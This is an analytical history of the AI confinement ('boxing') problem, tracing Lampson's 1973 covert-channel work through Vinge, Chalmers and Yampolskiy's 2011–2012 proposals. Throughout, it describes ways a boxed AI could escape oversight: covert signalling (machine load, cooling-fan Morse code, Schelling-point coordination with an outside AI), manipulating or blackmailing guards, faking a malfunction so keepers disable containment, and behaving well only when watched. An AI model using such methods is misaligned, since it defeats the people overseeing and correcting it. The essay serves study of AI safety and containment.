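# The AI confinement problem as formulated at the University of Louisville, 2011–2012

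## Confining programs and confining minds before 2011

The AI confinement problem is how to run a possibly dangerous artificial intelligence in a restricted environment, so that people can benefit from its work but it cannot exchange information with the outside world without authorisation. Writers usually call this environment an AI box, meaning an isolated computer system with few inputs and outputs, all restricted. Many proposals put an oracle AI, a system confined to answering questions, in the box.

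Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, stated the AI confinement problem under that name in 2011 and 2012. His article *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, defined the problem, reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposed a protocol for a more secure confinement environment. The abstract claimed only that the protocol "might delay" the bad effects of superintelligence while people drew on the good ones. In a chapter, *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), he reviewed how philosophers, economists, roboticists and others proposed to handle superintelligent machines that lack common sense. Yampolskiy had a background in security. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, interviewed him some years later and listed cybersecurity, behavioural biometrics and digital forensics among his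 fields, along with AI safety.

The full title of the 2012 article combines terms from two literatures. "Confinement problem" is a computer security term dating from 1973. "Leakproofing" comes from a philosopher's 2010 paper, which followed a quarter of a century of argument about whether anyone could confine a machine more intelligent than its makers.

### Lampson's untrusted program

Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, named the confinement problem in a three-page paper, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He considered a customer who wants to run somebody else's program, which he called a service, on private data, as when a firm runs a hired tax program over its own accounts. Designers of operating systems already knew how to keep the service away from files that the customer had not opened to it. It was harder to protect the data that the customer had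 to give the service for it to do its job.

A bad service can harm a customer by producing wrong results or by leaking the customer's data to the service's owner. Wrong results at least give the customer evidence for a claim, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson addressed leaks, and defined a program as confined if it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. He wanted rules that would confine any program, including one written to cheat, and he accepted that some programs would stop working under them.

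To give readers a feel for the difficulty he listed possible leaks, numbered from 0 to 6:

0. The service has memory. It collects data, waits for its owner to call it, and hands them over.
1. It writes the data into a permanent file in its owner's directory.
2. It creates a temporary file, which honest programs also need to do, and gives the owner access before the job ends and the file disappears.
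3. It sends a message to one of the owner's running programs through the system's ordinary message facility.
4. It encodes data in the bill, since the owner must get a copy of the bill.
5. It opens and closes files in a pattern. On a system that forbids reading and writing a file at the same time, a program can find out whether another program has the file open by trying to open it, so each file works as a switch that one program sets and the other reads.
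6. It varies its load on the machine, and a program of the owner's, running at the same time, observes the machine's performance.

Lampson credited the last two to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. The file trick uses three files. One represents the bit being sent, the second signals to the receiver that a bit is ready, and the third signals to the sender that the receiver has read it. The two programs repeat this cycle for each bit, and none of the data appears in the contents of a file.

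Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. *Storage* channels are anything kept by the supervisor (the core of the operating system) that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. *Legitimate* channels are outputs the service is meant to have, such as the bill. *Covert* channels, such as the load on the machine, were never meant to carry information. Lampson thought storage channels were fairly easy to deal with once someone had identified them. Against the file trick, for instance, the supervisor can make a copy for the confined program to go on reading, so that a program trying to write to the file cannot detect that it was open. He found the bill and the load harder to deal with.

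### Why a noisy channel still leaks

Lampson gave no figures for the load signal, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the service and its owner's program have agreed to divide time into one-second intervals. The service computes for the whole interval to send a 1 and waits on the disk to send a 0. The owner's program times a fixed piece of its own work in each interval and takes a slow result as a 1 and a fast one as a 0. Other people's jobs also slow the machine down, so the program often misreads the signal. Suppose that it is wrong 45 per cent of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin, and that the errors in different intervals are independent.

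The service can simply repeat itself. If it sends each bit 1,001 times and the receiver takes the majority, the receiver ends up with the wrong bit less than once in a thousand. That costs about seventeen minutes per bit, and cleverer codes do much better. Claude Shannon's information theory gives the ceiling for a channel of this sort, in bits per interval, as

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

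where p is the chance of misreading an interval. With p at 0.45, C is about 0.0072. At one interval per second that is one bit every 138 seconds or so, enough to carry a 128-bit encryption key out of the machine in about five hours. C falls to zero only when p is exactly one half, in other words when the service's behaviour has no detectable effect on the machine at all. This is what Lampson meant when he wrote that information would get through reliably however small the effect, provided it was not zero. Noise slows the leak down. It does not close it.

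### The confinement rules

Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, which closes leak 0. With that rule in place, only one more is needed. He called it *total isolation*, and it forbids a confined program to call any other program. Almost nothing useful can run that way, because programs depend on the supervisor for input, output and processor time. The last two leaks run through those services.

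Lampson replaced total isolation with a weaker rule, *transitivity*, under which a confined program may call another program if the customer trusts that program or the system confines it as well. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it to close every remaining channel. For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, which lets the customer determine everything the confined program puts into them. This includes the bill, although Lampson admitted that letting customers dictate their own bills sounds absurd. The vendor can publish its specifications, the customer can compute the bill from them, and the service can refuse the job, as with purchase orders in industry. Under *enforcement*, the supervisor makes the program's actual behaviour match what the customer specified, for example by slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk accesses.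 This may take a lot of computing resources. A customer who can tolerate some leakage can reduce the overhead by only limiting how many bits an hour the covert channels can carry.

All of this requires a complete list of channels, and Lampson conceded that there was not likely to be any "rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He treated his own examples as the full list because they covered every possibility he had been able to think of. That is adequate for a plausibility argument, which is all he claimed to offer, but it is a weak guarantee because nobody will mask a channel that nobody has thought of. The guarantee gets weaker as the confined program or its designer becomes more capable relative to the person who wrote the list.

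Two other features of the 1973 problem change when the program is an advanced AI. In Lampson's version, the service may send its customer anything, and only a leak to a third party counts as a failure. With a boxed AI, the customer is one of the people at risk, because the answer itself may do the damage. Masking also fails, because a customer can work out a bill in advance but not the answer of a machine consulted for its superior knowledge. Lampson could limit the legitimate channel to a few bits or tens of bits just by restricting the form of the bill, but with an advanced AI this channel becomes the main weakness in the confinement.

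### Drexler's proposal and Vinge's objection

Writers on superintelligence came to the idea of a box in a different way. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, put more emphasis on physical barriers. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) outlined a sealed laboratory for experiments with molecular machines. A later text on the Foresight Institute's website explains that a whole laboratory can be tiny because a cubic micron has room for millions of components. A wall one centimetre thick around a micron-sized device is like a wall kilometres thick around a person, and a spark of static electricity is enough to incinerate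 the device, so a researcher can experiment freely with what is sealed inside.

Drexler held a similar hope for machines of superhuman intelligence. According to Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that people could confine such machines physically or by rules, examine their results and use them safely. This is the basic form of the AI box. It differs from the nanotechnology laboratory in an important way, because the laboratory's wall only has to stop matter, while a thinking machine is worth building only if its results come out.

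Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, called confinement "intrinsically impractical." He imagined a prisoner locked in a house with limited data access to the outside, whose masters thought a million times more slowly than he did. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of his own time, the prisoner could think up "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. At that ratio, the prisoner would have ten years to plan in a little over five minutes of the masters' time.

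In Lampson's terms, this is an escape through the legitimate channel. The masters ask for advice and follow it, so no lock has to fail and no covert signal has to pass. Vinge also noted that he had chosen the easy case. He considered a human-like mind at high speed only "weak superhumanity" and suspected that a better kind of mind would differ far more, much as a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight.

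The argument proves less than Vinge took from it. Speed lets the prisoner write better messages, but he cannot get more of them read, since the masters still read at their own pace and can refuse to read at all. Time to think also cannot replace knowledge, so a prisoner with limited data about his masters may spend a century on a plan that fails because of something he had no means of finding out. Vinge also does not specify what kind of advice the masters have agreed to act on. The prisoner is in a far worse position if they will accept only a number that they can check than if they will build whatever he describes. Vinge did establish that confining the prisoner does not make his messages safe, and that watching the conversation in real time gives a slow overseer no obvious protection.

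Vinge objected separately to the other half of Drexler's proposal, the built-in rules. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous version. The same pressure presumably applies to physical boxes, since every restriction on the output also makes the machine less useful to its owner.

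### Chalmers and the leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers brought these questions into an academic journal, which published Yampolskiy's article two years later. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He divided safety measures into internal constraints, on how the machine is made, and external constraints, on its relations with people.

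Chalmers's internal constraints include the oracle idea, which is to build a system that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. Such a system seems less risky, at least in responsible hands. Chalmers was not sure that the approach was feasible and thought it unstable in the long run, since someone would eventually build machines with minds more like ours, if only by emulating a brain. He granted that it might be a useful first step but did not discuss it further.

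He gave more room to the box, in the form of a virtual world. A machine with a body competes with people for space and energy and can act on them physically. A machine inside a simulation can do as it likes there while its makers study it in many environments, and they can decide later whether to give it access to the real world. The ideal version he called the *leakproof singularity*: people create AI and AI+ in a virtual environment from which nothing can leak out, with the laws of the simulated world set up so that no action taken inside it can bring about a leak. (His contrast was *The Matrix*, a film in which swallowing a red pill lets one out.)

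Chalmers then argued that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". To be useful or even interesting to people, a system must have some effect on them. At a minimum they have to observe it, and once they do, some information has left the simulation and affected the world. A system that nobody could observe would be secure, but there would be no reason to build it.

On its own, that argument is about definitions and shows little. A researcher who learns one fact from a screen has received information, but the AI is still in the box. To show how leaking information could lead to leaking systems, Chalmers turned to the people outside the box. He argued that the makers would presumably have some means of giving the AI greater access, because many of the benefits depend on that access. An AI+ that could talk to them could describe the diseases it would cure and the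 lives it would save in the coming months if they let it out. An AI++ could reverse-engineer human psychology and work out which communications would get it released. In a footnote, Chalmers cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-played experiments, in which one person, playing the AI, tries to talk another into opening the box.

Cutting off conversation is not enough to confine an AI++. If it has access to human texts, it can use them to model its observers and then behave, inside its own world, in whatever way will lead them to release it. Its makers must therefore also stop information from leaking in, by not talking to it, giving it nothing about humanity, and removing quirks from the simulated world that might reveal a designer. Even then, Chalmers thought, an AI++ might find hints they had missed, or plan an escape merely because designers might exist. He concluded that a superintelligence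 that wanted to leave a virtual world would almost certainly succeed.

Chalmers's argument assumes an AI that wants to get out, and he said openly that treating such systems as having wants was a working assumption. It also assumes that an AI++ has abilities nobody can test, so the "almost certainly" is a judgement about a machine defined as vastly better than any human. The argument against a perfect box for an AI++ is still persuasive, mainly because the person with the power to open the box is part of the system. It is much weaker against a good box for a less capable system, and Chalmers did not press it there. He thought that with early AI and AI+ people could reasonably expect at least an initial period of watching the machines without handing over control, and that building them in virtual worlds was almost certainly safer than giving them bodies.

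He also noted that a virtual world runs only as fast as the computer underneath it, which limits any intelligence explosion inside, and he counted that as a possible advantage. Switching off early systems that turned out badly might be a form of genocide if they were conscious, but their makers could slow the simulation's clock instead and work on something else. If the systems turned out well, people could lower the barriers in stages, beginning with limited communication.

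The difficulty lies in those stages, and Chalmers did not say how to manage them. For safety, he advised giving the machine as little information as possible and observing it without communicating, yet a machine that knows nothing of human biology will not cure a human disease. Lampson's compromise could at least be measured, since it accepted a certain number of leaked bits in exchange for a cheaper system. Counting bits gives a rough measure of lost secrets, but it works badly for advice, because "yes, it is safe to build" is a single bit and may be the most dangerous thing a boxed machine could send. Neither Lampson's security note nor Chalmers's philosophy paper settled how much useful output the keepers of a boxed AI could let out, and at what risk.

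## Why the Louisville work turned to restriction in 2011

Yampolskiy arrived at AI confinement by reviewing the competing proposals. He presented that review, *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, on 3 October 2011 at the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI) conference at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki. According to PT-AI's *Program* (2011), he spoke again the next day, on "artificial intelligence safety engineering", and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford followed him in the same room with a talk on using and controlling a dangerous oracle AI. Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, lectured on "the control problem" that afternoon. According to PT-AI's website, Springer published both of Yampolskiy's talks in one volume in September 2012, with a 2013 copyright date. His confinement article was already in print by then, so most readers saw the proposal before the review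 that led to it.

### The Singularity Paradox

The "singularity" here is the intelligence explosion that Good had predicted. Yampolskiy used the term Singularity Paradox for the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". In his example, scientists order such a machine to make all people happy. Anyone would understand this as a request for things like health, wealth and loving relationships. The machine might instead kill everybody, since nobody would then be unhappy. It might lobotomise people, surgically fix smiles on their faces, or give them a daily mixture of cocaine, ecstasy and other drugs. Each of these satisfies some literal reading of the order, and the machine would pick whichever was fastest or needed the fewest resources.

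A machine can understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it, so "paradox" overstates the difficulty. Yampolskiy and Fox later drew nearly the same distinction in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They pointed out that a machine could pass a "moral Turing test" by correctly predicting people's answers to moral questions without showing any motivation to act morally. If that is right, the problem lies in the machine's goals, and more intelligence will not fix it. This matters less for confinement than for other remedies, because a box is meant to hold the machine whether it misunderstands its keepers or understands them and pursues a different goal.

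### Five classes of response

Yampolskiy sorted dozens of proposals into five classes. One class, *prevention of development*, means stopping anyone from building advanced AI. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful processors, and the technologist Bill Joy wanted researchers to give up the work under a verification regime like the one for biological weapons. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist, proposed a "Singularity Steward", an AI that would monitor the whole world for dangerous technology. Yampolskiy replied that a ban must be global and enforceable, but that no world government exists to pass one and a rogue scientist could break it anyway. He thought the Steward would be as hard to make safe as the AI it was supposed to prevent.

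*Restricted deployment* covers AI boxes, Chalmers's leakproof worlds and oracles. Yampolskiy noted that oracles could range from one that answers any question to one that may only reply yes, no or unknown on a single subject.

*Incorporation into society* relies on law, trade or upbringing. The economist Robin Hanson expected that robots with a secure place in the economy would have little reason to exterminate people, and the novelist David Brin imagined giving machines humanoid bodies and raising them as children. Yampolskiy thought these ideas were easy to implement but doubted they would do much good. He remarked that even human children often disappoint their parents. A machine with no legal status, no money and a mind unlike ours has no obvious reason to care about human institutions, and even a slightly intelligent one would find the loopholes in them.

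Proposals for *self-monitoring* put the safeguard inside the machines. They include Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and Armstrong's proposed chain of AIs, in which people would monitor the most intelligent system through progressively weaker ones. Yampolskiy argued that no set of rules covers every situation and that the chain replaces one hard problem with a harder one. He thought much more highly of Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI*, a machine with a lasting desire for humanity's good, which he called "very likely to work if implemented correctly". But nobody knew how to build one, and it was unlikely to be easier to build than a machine without that desire.

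Yampolskiy grouped the remaining proposals as *indirect solutions*: hoping that machines will need us, hoping for luck, denying that a singularity will happen, and merging with machines through brain implants or by copying minds into computers. He considered merging feasible and likely to work, but feared that people would lose their own humanity in defending humankind. His standards of evidence slipped in this part of the survey. He mentioned, without expressing doubt, experiments in which human consciousness supposedly affected random number generators as one reason machines might want people around.

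### The case for an imperfect box

This comparison did not favor restriction. Yampolskiy reported that the "general consensus" among researchers seemed to be that nobody could maintain confinement successfully. He cited Vinge, Chalmers and Yudkowsky, who had talked his way out of the box in some of his role-played games. Three researchers are weak evidence of a consensus, and Chalmers only partly supports it, since he still recommended virtual worlds for early systems.

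Yampolskiy answered sceptics by pointing out that no one had proved mathematically that long-term restriction is impossible. The lack of such a proof justifies continuing to study restriction, but not relying on it. It also gives no reason to prefer restriction to Friendly AI, which no one had proved impossible either.

Yampolskiy's comparison with prisons is better. Some prisoners escape even from maximum-security facilities, yet prisons make society safer overall, so a barrier can be worth having without being perfect. However, a prison system can tolerate a few escapes because it holds many inmates, most of them are no cleverer than their guards, and the police can usually recapture those who get out. A machine more intelligent than its guards might need to escape only once. Yampolskiy later put more emphasis on the difference between AI and ordinary security. In *Artificial Intelligence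 Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) still recommended borrowing ideas from security experts, but they considered only narrow AI failures comparable to security failures and general AI failures fundamentally different.

In 2011 Yampolskiy claimed only that restriction might bring "some short term relief", especially in the early stages of truly intelligent machines, and give people a little more time to prepare a better response. The value of that time depends on how long the better response takes. To use invented numbers, a box with a one in ten chance of failing each year has about a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years, which is well worth having if researchers can find a permanent solution in that time. If they need twenty-five years, the chance that the box lasts long enough falls to about 7 per cent.

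The argument also assumes that nobody else is running a similar machine without a box, since a laboratory's box gives no protection against machines outside it. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, interviewed Yampolskiy after these papers and asked about preventing dangerous machines altogether. Yampolskiy said that he would not be surprised if the first AI came out of a garage, and that not much could be done to stop it.

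### Funding and respectability

Yampolskiy also favoured restriction because he considered it one of the approaches that scientists were most likely to accept. He reasoned that work on related subjects was well funded and "highly publishable", and listed computer and network security, encryption, viruses, cyber-warfare and the detection of steganography (hiding messages in innocent-looking data).

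The turn to restriction made sense in 2011. According to Yampolskiy, a few devoted enthusiasts had done most of the work on superintelligence informally, on forums, blogs and personal websites. He ended the survey by calling for the subject to join mainstream science, but mainstream AI researchers were doubtful. He quoted a 2009 report from a panel of the AAAI, their American association, which recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. A security researcher with no opinion on the singularity could still recognise the problem of stopping a program from leaking information, and could publish on it.

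The choice also suited Yampolskiy's skills. He had already worked on recognising malicious software agents by their behaviour, and on "artimetrics", his name for identifying AI agents, robots and virtual-reality avatars. He suggested artimetrics as training for the experts who would vet questions to a boxed AI.

None of this is evidence that confinement would succeed, and Yampolskiy did not claim it was. There is also a risk that researchers will concentrate on the parts of the problem that their tools fit. Security specialists know how to look for a message hidden in an answer, but that skill doesn't help against open advice like that which freed Vinge's prisoner. Yampolskiy considered Friendly AI well suited to mainstream research too, and warned against putting "all our eggs in one basket".

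### AI safety engineering against machine ethics

The second Thessaloniki talk named the wider programme. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) contrasted it with machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines capable of moral decisions. He complained that most papers in the field only argued over which convictions to install, whether Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish. He argued that no choice could satisfy all of humanity because ethical norms are not universal, and that machines with human-like moral performance would also commit human-like immoral acts. He wanted scientific work on how to make machines "inherently safe and law abiding".

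When Muehlhauser asked him to explain the difference, Yampolskiy compared safety engineering to product design, in which the maker worries only about liability and asks whether the system strictly follows its formal specification. In his example, a fully autonomous military drone that decides whom to fire at has to make an ethical judgement, while one that finds possible targets and leaves the decision to a person does not. He conceded that real cases are less clear-cut.

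Most of the programme's technical content in 2011 was about confinement. Yampolskiy summarised earlier ideas for boxes and his own protocol, then set a "grand challenge" about machines that redesign themselves. Their safety mechanisms should still work after thousands of generations without human interference, and each generation should ideally produce a proof of its own safety for people to check. He acknowledged serious obstacles to this, because errors multiply as a system becomes more complex, a single bug voids the guarantee, and a hardware fault can introduce that bug after the design is complete.

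Yampolskiy and Fox added an obstacle from logic, Löb's theorem. It states that if a formal system T strong enough for arithmetic proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. If T could prove this conditional for every statement P, it would therefore prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This is a problem for a machine that accepts only proofs in T and must decide whether to approve a successor that reasons in the same way, because the machine cannot prove in general that whatever the successor proves will be true. Yampolskiy and Fox said only that the theorem "may" rule out the safety proofs they wanted.

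Yampolskiy also argued that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level or above, is unethical. He proposed review boards, like those for medical experiments, that could withhold funds from such projects or ban them. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the survey he had presented the day before, which argued that bans would not work. In the longer paper, Yampolskiy and Fox observed that university review boards regulate experiments despite limited formal powers, and that biologists have largely kept to the limits on recombinant DNA research that they agreed at Asilomar in 1975. Both examples involve scientists who belong to institutions and care about their standing in them.

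Some who feared superintelligence wanted to keep machine ethics rather than replace it. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended developing a version suited to an intelligence explosion. They thought the most promising basis was "ideal preference" theories, which hold, roughly, that what is good is what people would want if they were better informed.

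### Can one reject constraints and propose a box?

Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate at Muehlhauser's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, expanded the second talk into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which the journal *Topoi* published online in August 2012. In the abstract, they call it misguided to try to limit the harm AIs do "by constraining their behavior". Yampolskiy had not made this objection in the abstract of his own version, and he had just published a protocol for constraining an AI.

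Part of the conflict is only apparent, because Yampolskiy and Fox were attacking rules for the machine to follow, such as Asimov's laws, and the use of law and punishment to control it. In his solo paper, Yampolskiy had quoted Hanson with approval on the value of law-abiding robots. In the joint paper, he and Fox called Hanson's extension of the idea to vastly more capable machines "incorrect", because such machines could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything people might offer in trade. A box is a different kind of constraint because it can work without changing the machine's goals or what it attempts, as long as it controls what gets out. Yampolskiy and Fox therefore presented the confinement protocol as part of safety engineering.

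Their reason for rejecting rules also applies to boxes. They wrote that "superintelligent agents can probably outwit every constraint imposed by humans", and a box is such a constraint. They acknowledged that any boxing strategy might fail against a superintelligence, and called boxing a "stopgap measure". Complete physical isolation is impossible because even the tiny electrical currents that run the machine interact with the outside world. For lasting safety, they wrote, the AI "must want to cooperate". Their position is consistent if confinement is meant for the period before superhuman intelligence arrives, with good values taking over afterwards.

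That reading creates a difficulty for the confinement proposal. Confinement was attractive because it would let people use a superintelligence's abilities, but Yampolskiy and Fox defended it mainly for machines below that level. The obvious solution is a machine that is superhuman at medicine, for example, but no better than a person at manipulation or escape. Their view made such a machine unlikely, because they held that an AI that surpasses human intelligence can "ipso facto" outwit the people reviewing its questions. This treats intelligence as a single scale, a strong assumption that they did not argue for.

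Yampolskiy may never have shared the confidence in good values expressed in the joint paper. When Muehlhauser suggested that fully autonomous machines would have to want what we want, Yampolskiy answered that every step towards Friendly AI was "simply impossible". He argued that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and that nobody could verify that a self-modifying machine more intelligent than us would keep to them. He also expected such a machine to discard its friendliness as a bias, as some people discard a childhood religion. Muehlhauser replied that people are not built to pursue fixed ultimate goals, and that an agent built to do so would have no reason to regard those goals as irrational. This is a good reply to the point about bias, but it does not help anyone verify the machine's goals.

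Yampolskiy concluded that fully autonomous machines can never be safe and that nobody should build them, although he did not expect to persuade the world. He considered confinement and safety engineering temporary solutions: "at best this will delay the full outbreak of problems". In the survey he had wanted time to prepare a better response, but by the interview he saw no permanent, completely safe option. His remaining hopes were that AGI would prove too hard to build, that it would happen to be harmless, or that researchers would recognise the danger and slow down.

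## The 2012 definition and its list of ways out

Yampolskiy's confinement article appeared in volume 19 of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (pp. 194–214), in a symposium issue on Chalmers's singularity paper. The publisher dates it 1 January 2012. In the abstract, Yampolskiy said he aimed to "formalize" and address Chalmers's leakproofing. To formalize it he needed a definition, which he adapted from Lampson.

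Under his definition, solving the AI confinement problem means keeping an artificially intelligent entity in a confined environment and blocking every exchange of information with the outside, whether through legitimate or covert channels, unless the "confinement authority" has authorised the exchange. An AI that violates the confinement protocol has *escaped*.

### The parts of the definition

The definition covers entities with any level of intelligence and any goals. It includes both a chess program on an unplugged laptop, which anyone can confine, and Chalmers's AI++, which Chalmers was almost certain nobody could confine. Anyone who claims to have solved the AI confinement problem therefore has to specify which machines the solution works for.

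An environment is confined if somebody controls what crosses its boundary, so it can be a sealed computer or a simulated world. The definition leaves open where the boundary runs, including whether the people who talk to the machine are inside it. If they are, the protocol also has to govern what they do with its replies; otherwise, every reply they read has already left the environment.

Lampson did not need a confinement authority, because his customer owned the data and could decide who saw it. A dangerous AI can hurt people who have no part in running it, so somebody has to decide on their behalf. The definition does not specify whether the authority is a laboratory, a government or someone else, or require it to be competent.

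The authority's role also makes it unclear when persuasion counts as escape. Suppose the machine talks the head of a laboratory into connecting it to the internet. If the head is the confinement authority, then the authority has authorised the exchange and, on a literal reading of the definition, no escape has occurred. If a protocol forbids the connection and the head has no power to change it, the same act is an escape. Yampolskiy clearly meant manipulation to count, since it comes first in his list of escape routes.

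There are two ways to repair this. One is to disregard any permission the machine obtained by deceit or pressure, but then somebody has to distinguish manipulation from good advice. The other is for the authority to set the rules before anyone switches the machine on and give up the power to relax them while it runs. This is easier to check, but the keepers can't loosen a rule during the run if it turns out to be too strict.

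"Escape" also has a broader meaning here than in everyday use. A machine that leaks one forbidden bit has escaped, even if it is still on the same computer and its keepers can switch it off. This makes sense for a security protocol, because a designer who counts only the final breakout as a failure will notice the problem too late. But it puts a trivial lapse in the same category as a catastrophe, and risk analysts need to separate the two. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) treats escape from containment as one uncertain event on the way to disaster and considers the safety of the machine's goals separately.

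### From viruses to hazardous software

Yampolskiy introduced the danger by starting from *hazardous software*, a category that security researchers already knew. It covers software that can do harm, such as viruses, worms and Trojan horses. *Hazardous intelligent software* is hazardous software with the abilities of an advanced AI. The publisher lists this second term among the article's keywords.

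An ordinary virus follows a plan its author made in advance. Analysts can run a copy on an isolated machine, see what it does and write a filter that recognises it. Any trick it uses on people, such as a tempting attachment, is also fixed. An intelligent program could form its plans after seeing the defences. Big Think's *How Would We Contain Dangerous AI?* quotes Yampolskiy's warning that such a program can find new routes of attack, manipulate people in sophisticated ways and "re-use existing hardware components in unforeseen ways."

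The comparison with viruses supports part of Yampolskiy's case. Laboratories study malicious programs in isolation, and some of those programs already check whether they are running on an analyst's machine and stay inactive if they are. So the idea that a confined program might behave well because someone is watching is not purely speculative. Yampolskiy extended the comparison with dangerous materials to include a hazard symbol for AI. In the LessWrong forum thread *AI boxing is news somehow*, one reader objected to the symbol's "@" sign because that character stands for the player in some computer games.

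Virus analysts only want to learn how a virus works and can destroy it once they know, but the keepers of a boxed AI keep it running because they want it to do useful work. A virus also usually has a hostile author, whereas the AI in Yampolskiy's survey that kills everybody to end unhappiness is carrying out an order from well-meaning scientists. An AI can be hazardous without any malice in its design, and nobody can identify such an AI by looking for a malicious author.

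### Lampson's terms and what replaces them

| | Lampson, 1973 | Yampolskiy, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Confined party | A service program, possibly written to cheat | An artificially intelligent entity |
| Who sets the limits | The customer, who owns the data | The confinement authority |
| Forbidden recipients | Everyone except the customer | Everyone outside, unless the authority permits it |
| Legitimate channel | The bill | The answers |
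| Covert channel | Side effects such as the load on the machine | Side effects, including any that the AI discovers |
| Information flowing in | Necessary and harmless | A danger, because the AI can learn about its keepers |
| Failure | A leak of the customer's data | Escape |
| Resulting harm | Loss of secrecy | Whatever the AI can then do |

The difference in the last row changes the harm a leak can do. Lampson's customer knows which data are secret, but a boxed AI may let out something it invented itself, such as an instruction or a promise, so its keepers cannot list the secrets to protect.

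The term "covert channel" later changed its meaning. Lampson used it for a channel that nobody meant to carry information, and he expected designers to find and mask such channels. Yampolskiy's later essay, *The AI containment problem*, adds that the system's designers do not anticipate them. His example is an AI that sends signals in Morse code by controlling the processor's cooling fan. But Lampson had anticipated one covert channel, the load on the machine. If covert channels are unanticipated by definition, nobody can mask them, and the supervisor cannot finish the task Lampson gave it.

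*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, still gives Lampson's rules of total isolation, transitivity, masking and enforcement as the minimum requirements for confining an AI. This slightly misreads Lampson, who offered transitivity as a replacement for total isolation. A totally isolated program may not call any other program, so it doesn't need a rule about which ones it may call.

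A covert signal also needs a receiver. The owner of Lampson's service can set up a code in advance, but a newly built AI in a box has no such partner. Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012), a repost of a news article about the proposal, mentions "human sympathizers" who would pick up the signals from the fans, but they would have to know to listen for them. Covert channels are therefore a less urgent problem for a boxed AI than for Lampson's service, until the AI has an ally outside.

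That ally could be another AI. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) returned to Lampson's customer, service and owner, but supposed that the service and the owner can both reason about their situation. He relied on Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without discussing them, as two friends who lose each other in a station might both go to the main clock. If both programs identify the same fact about the customer as the most damaging, the service doesn't need to use the channel to specify which fact it means and can send only the fact's value, which may be a single bit.

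Limiting the capacity of a channel, as Lampson proposed, then gives much less protection than it seems to. Take an invented case in which the damaging fact is a diagnosis that one customer in a hundred has. The information in a yes-or-no fact with probability q is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

and for q = 0.01 this is about 0.08 bits. A limit of one bit an hour would keep a long document safe for years. With efficient coding over many customers, it would still let out about twelve diagnoses an hour.

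Schroeder de Witt concluded that a limit on leakage limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender does not reason strategically, the two parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact available. Ordinary capacity limits often meet the last condition when the harm is spread over many bits of a record, but not when it depends on a single fact. He acknowledged that researchers who measure information flow already knew that the amount of harm does not always match the amount of leakage, and he claimed only to have shown what this means for confinement.

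He described the 2012 article as extending Lampson's problem to a single agent, without discussing agents that must coordinate. That is fair, but much of his argument also applies to the single agent. The keepers read the AI's answers in plain language, so the AI needs no Schelling point to get a message to them. It only needs to choose the permitted answer with the largest effect.

### The ways out

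A chapter on the confinement problem in Yampolskiy's later book, *Artificial Superintelligence*, has headings for five kinds of escape: social engineering attacks, system resource attacks, "beyond current physics" attacks, pseudoscientific attacks and external causes. A separate heading, "Information in-leaking", follows. The 2012 article covers pseudoscientific attacks in section 2.1.4, which is consistent with their fourth place in the book's list. There is much more reason to take some of these routes seriously than others.

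*Social engineering* means getting past a security measure by manipulating people. Criminals already do this every day, without any new science. According to Big Think, Yampolskiy expected a conscious machine to manipulate, seduce, bribe and blackmail people to win its freedom. He also thought it might wear down a guard's mental health, for example by telling a religious guard about unfamiliar contradictions in his scripture. This is a weak example, since many believers have heard of such contradictions and kept their faith. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* describes a subtler trick, in which the machine pretends to malfunction so that its keepers temporarily disable the containment. Repairs are a familiar weak point in guarded facilities, and the trick would work even on a guard who has no intention of releasing anything. How much better than a skilled swindler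 a machine could become remains speculative.

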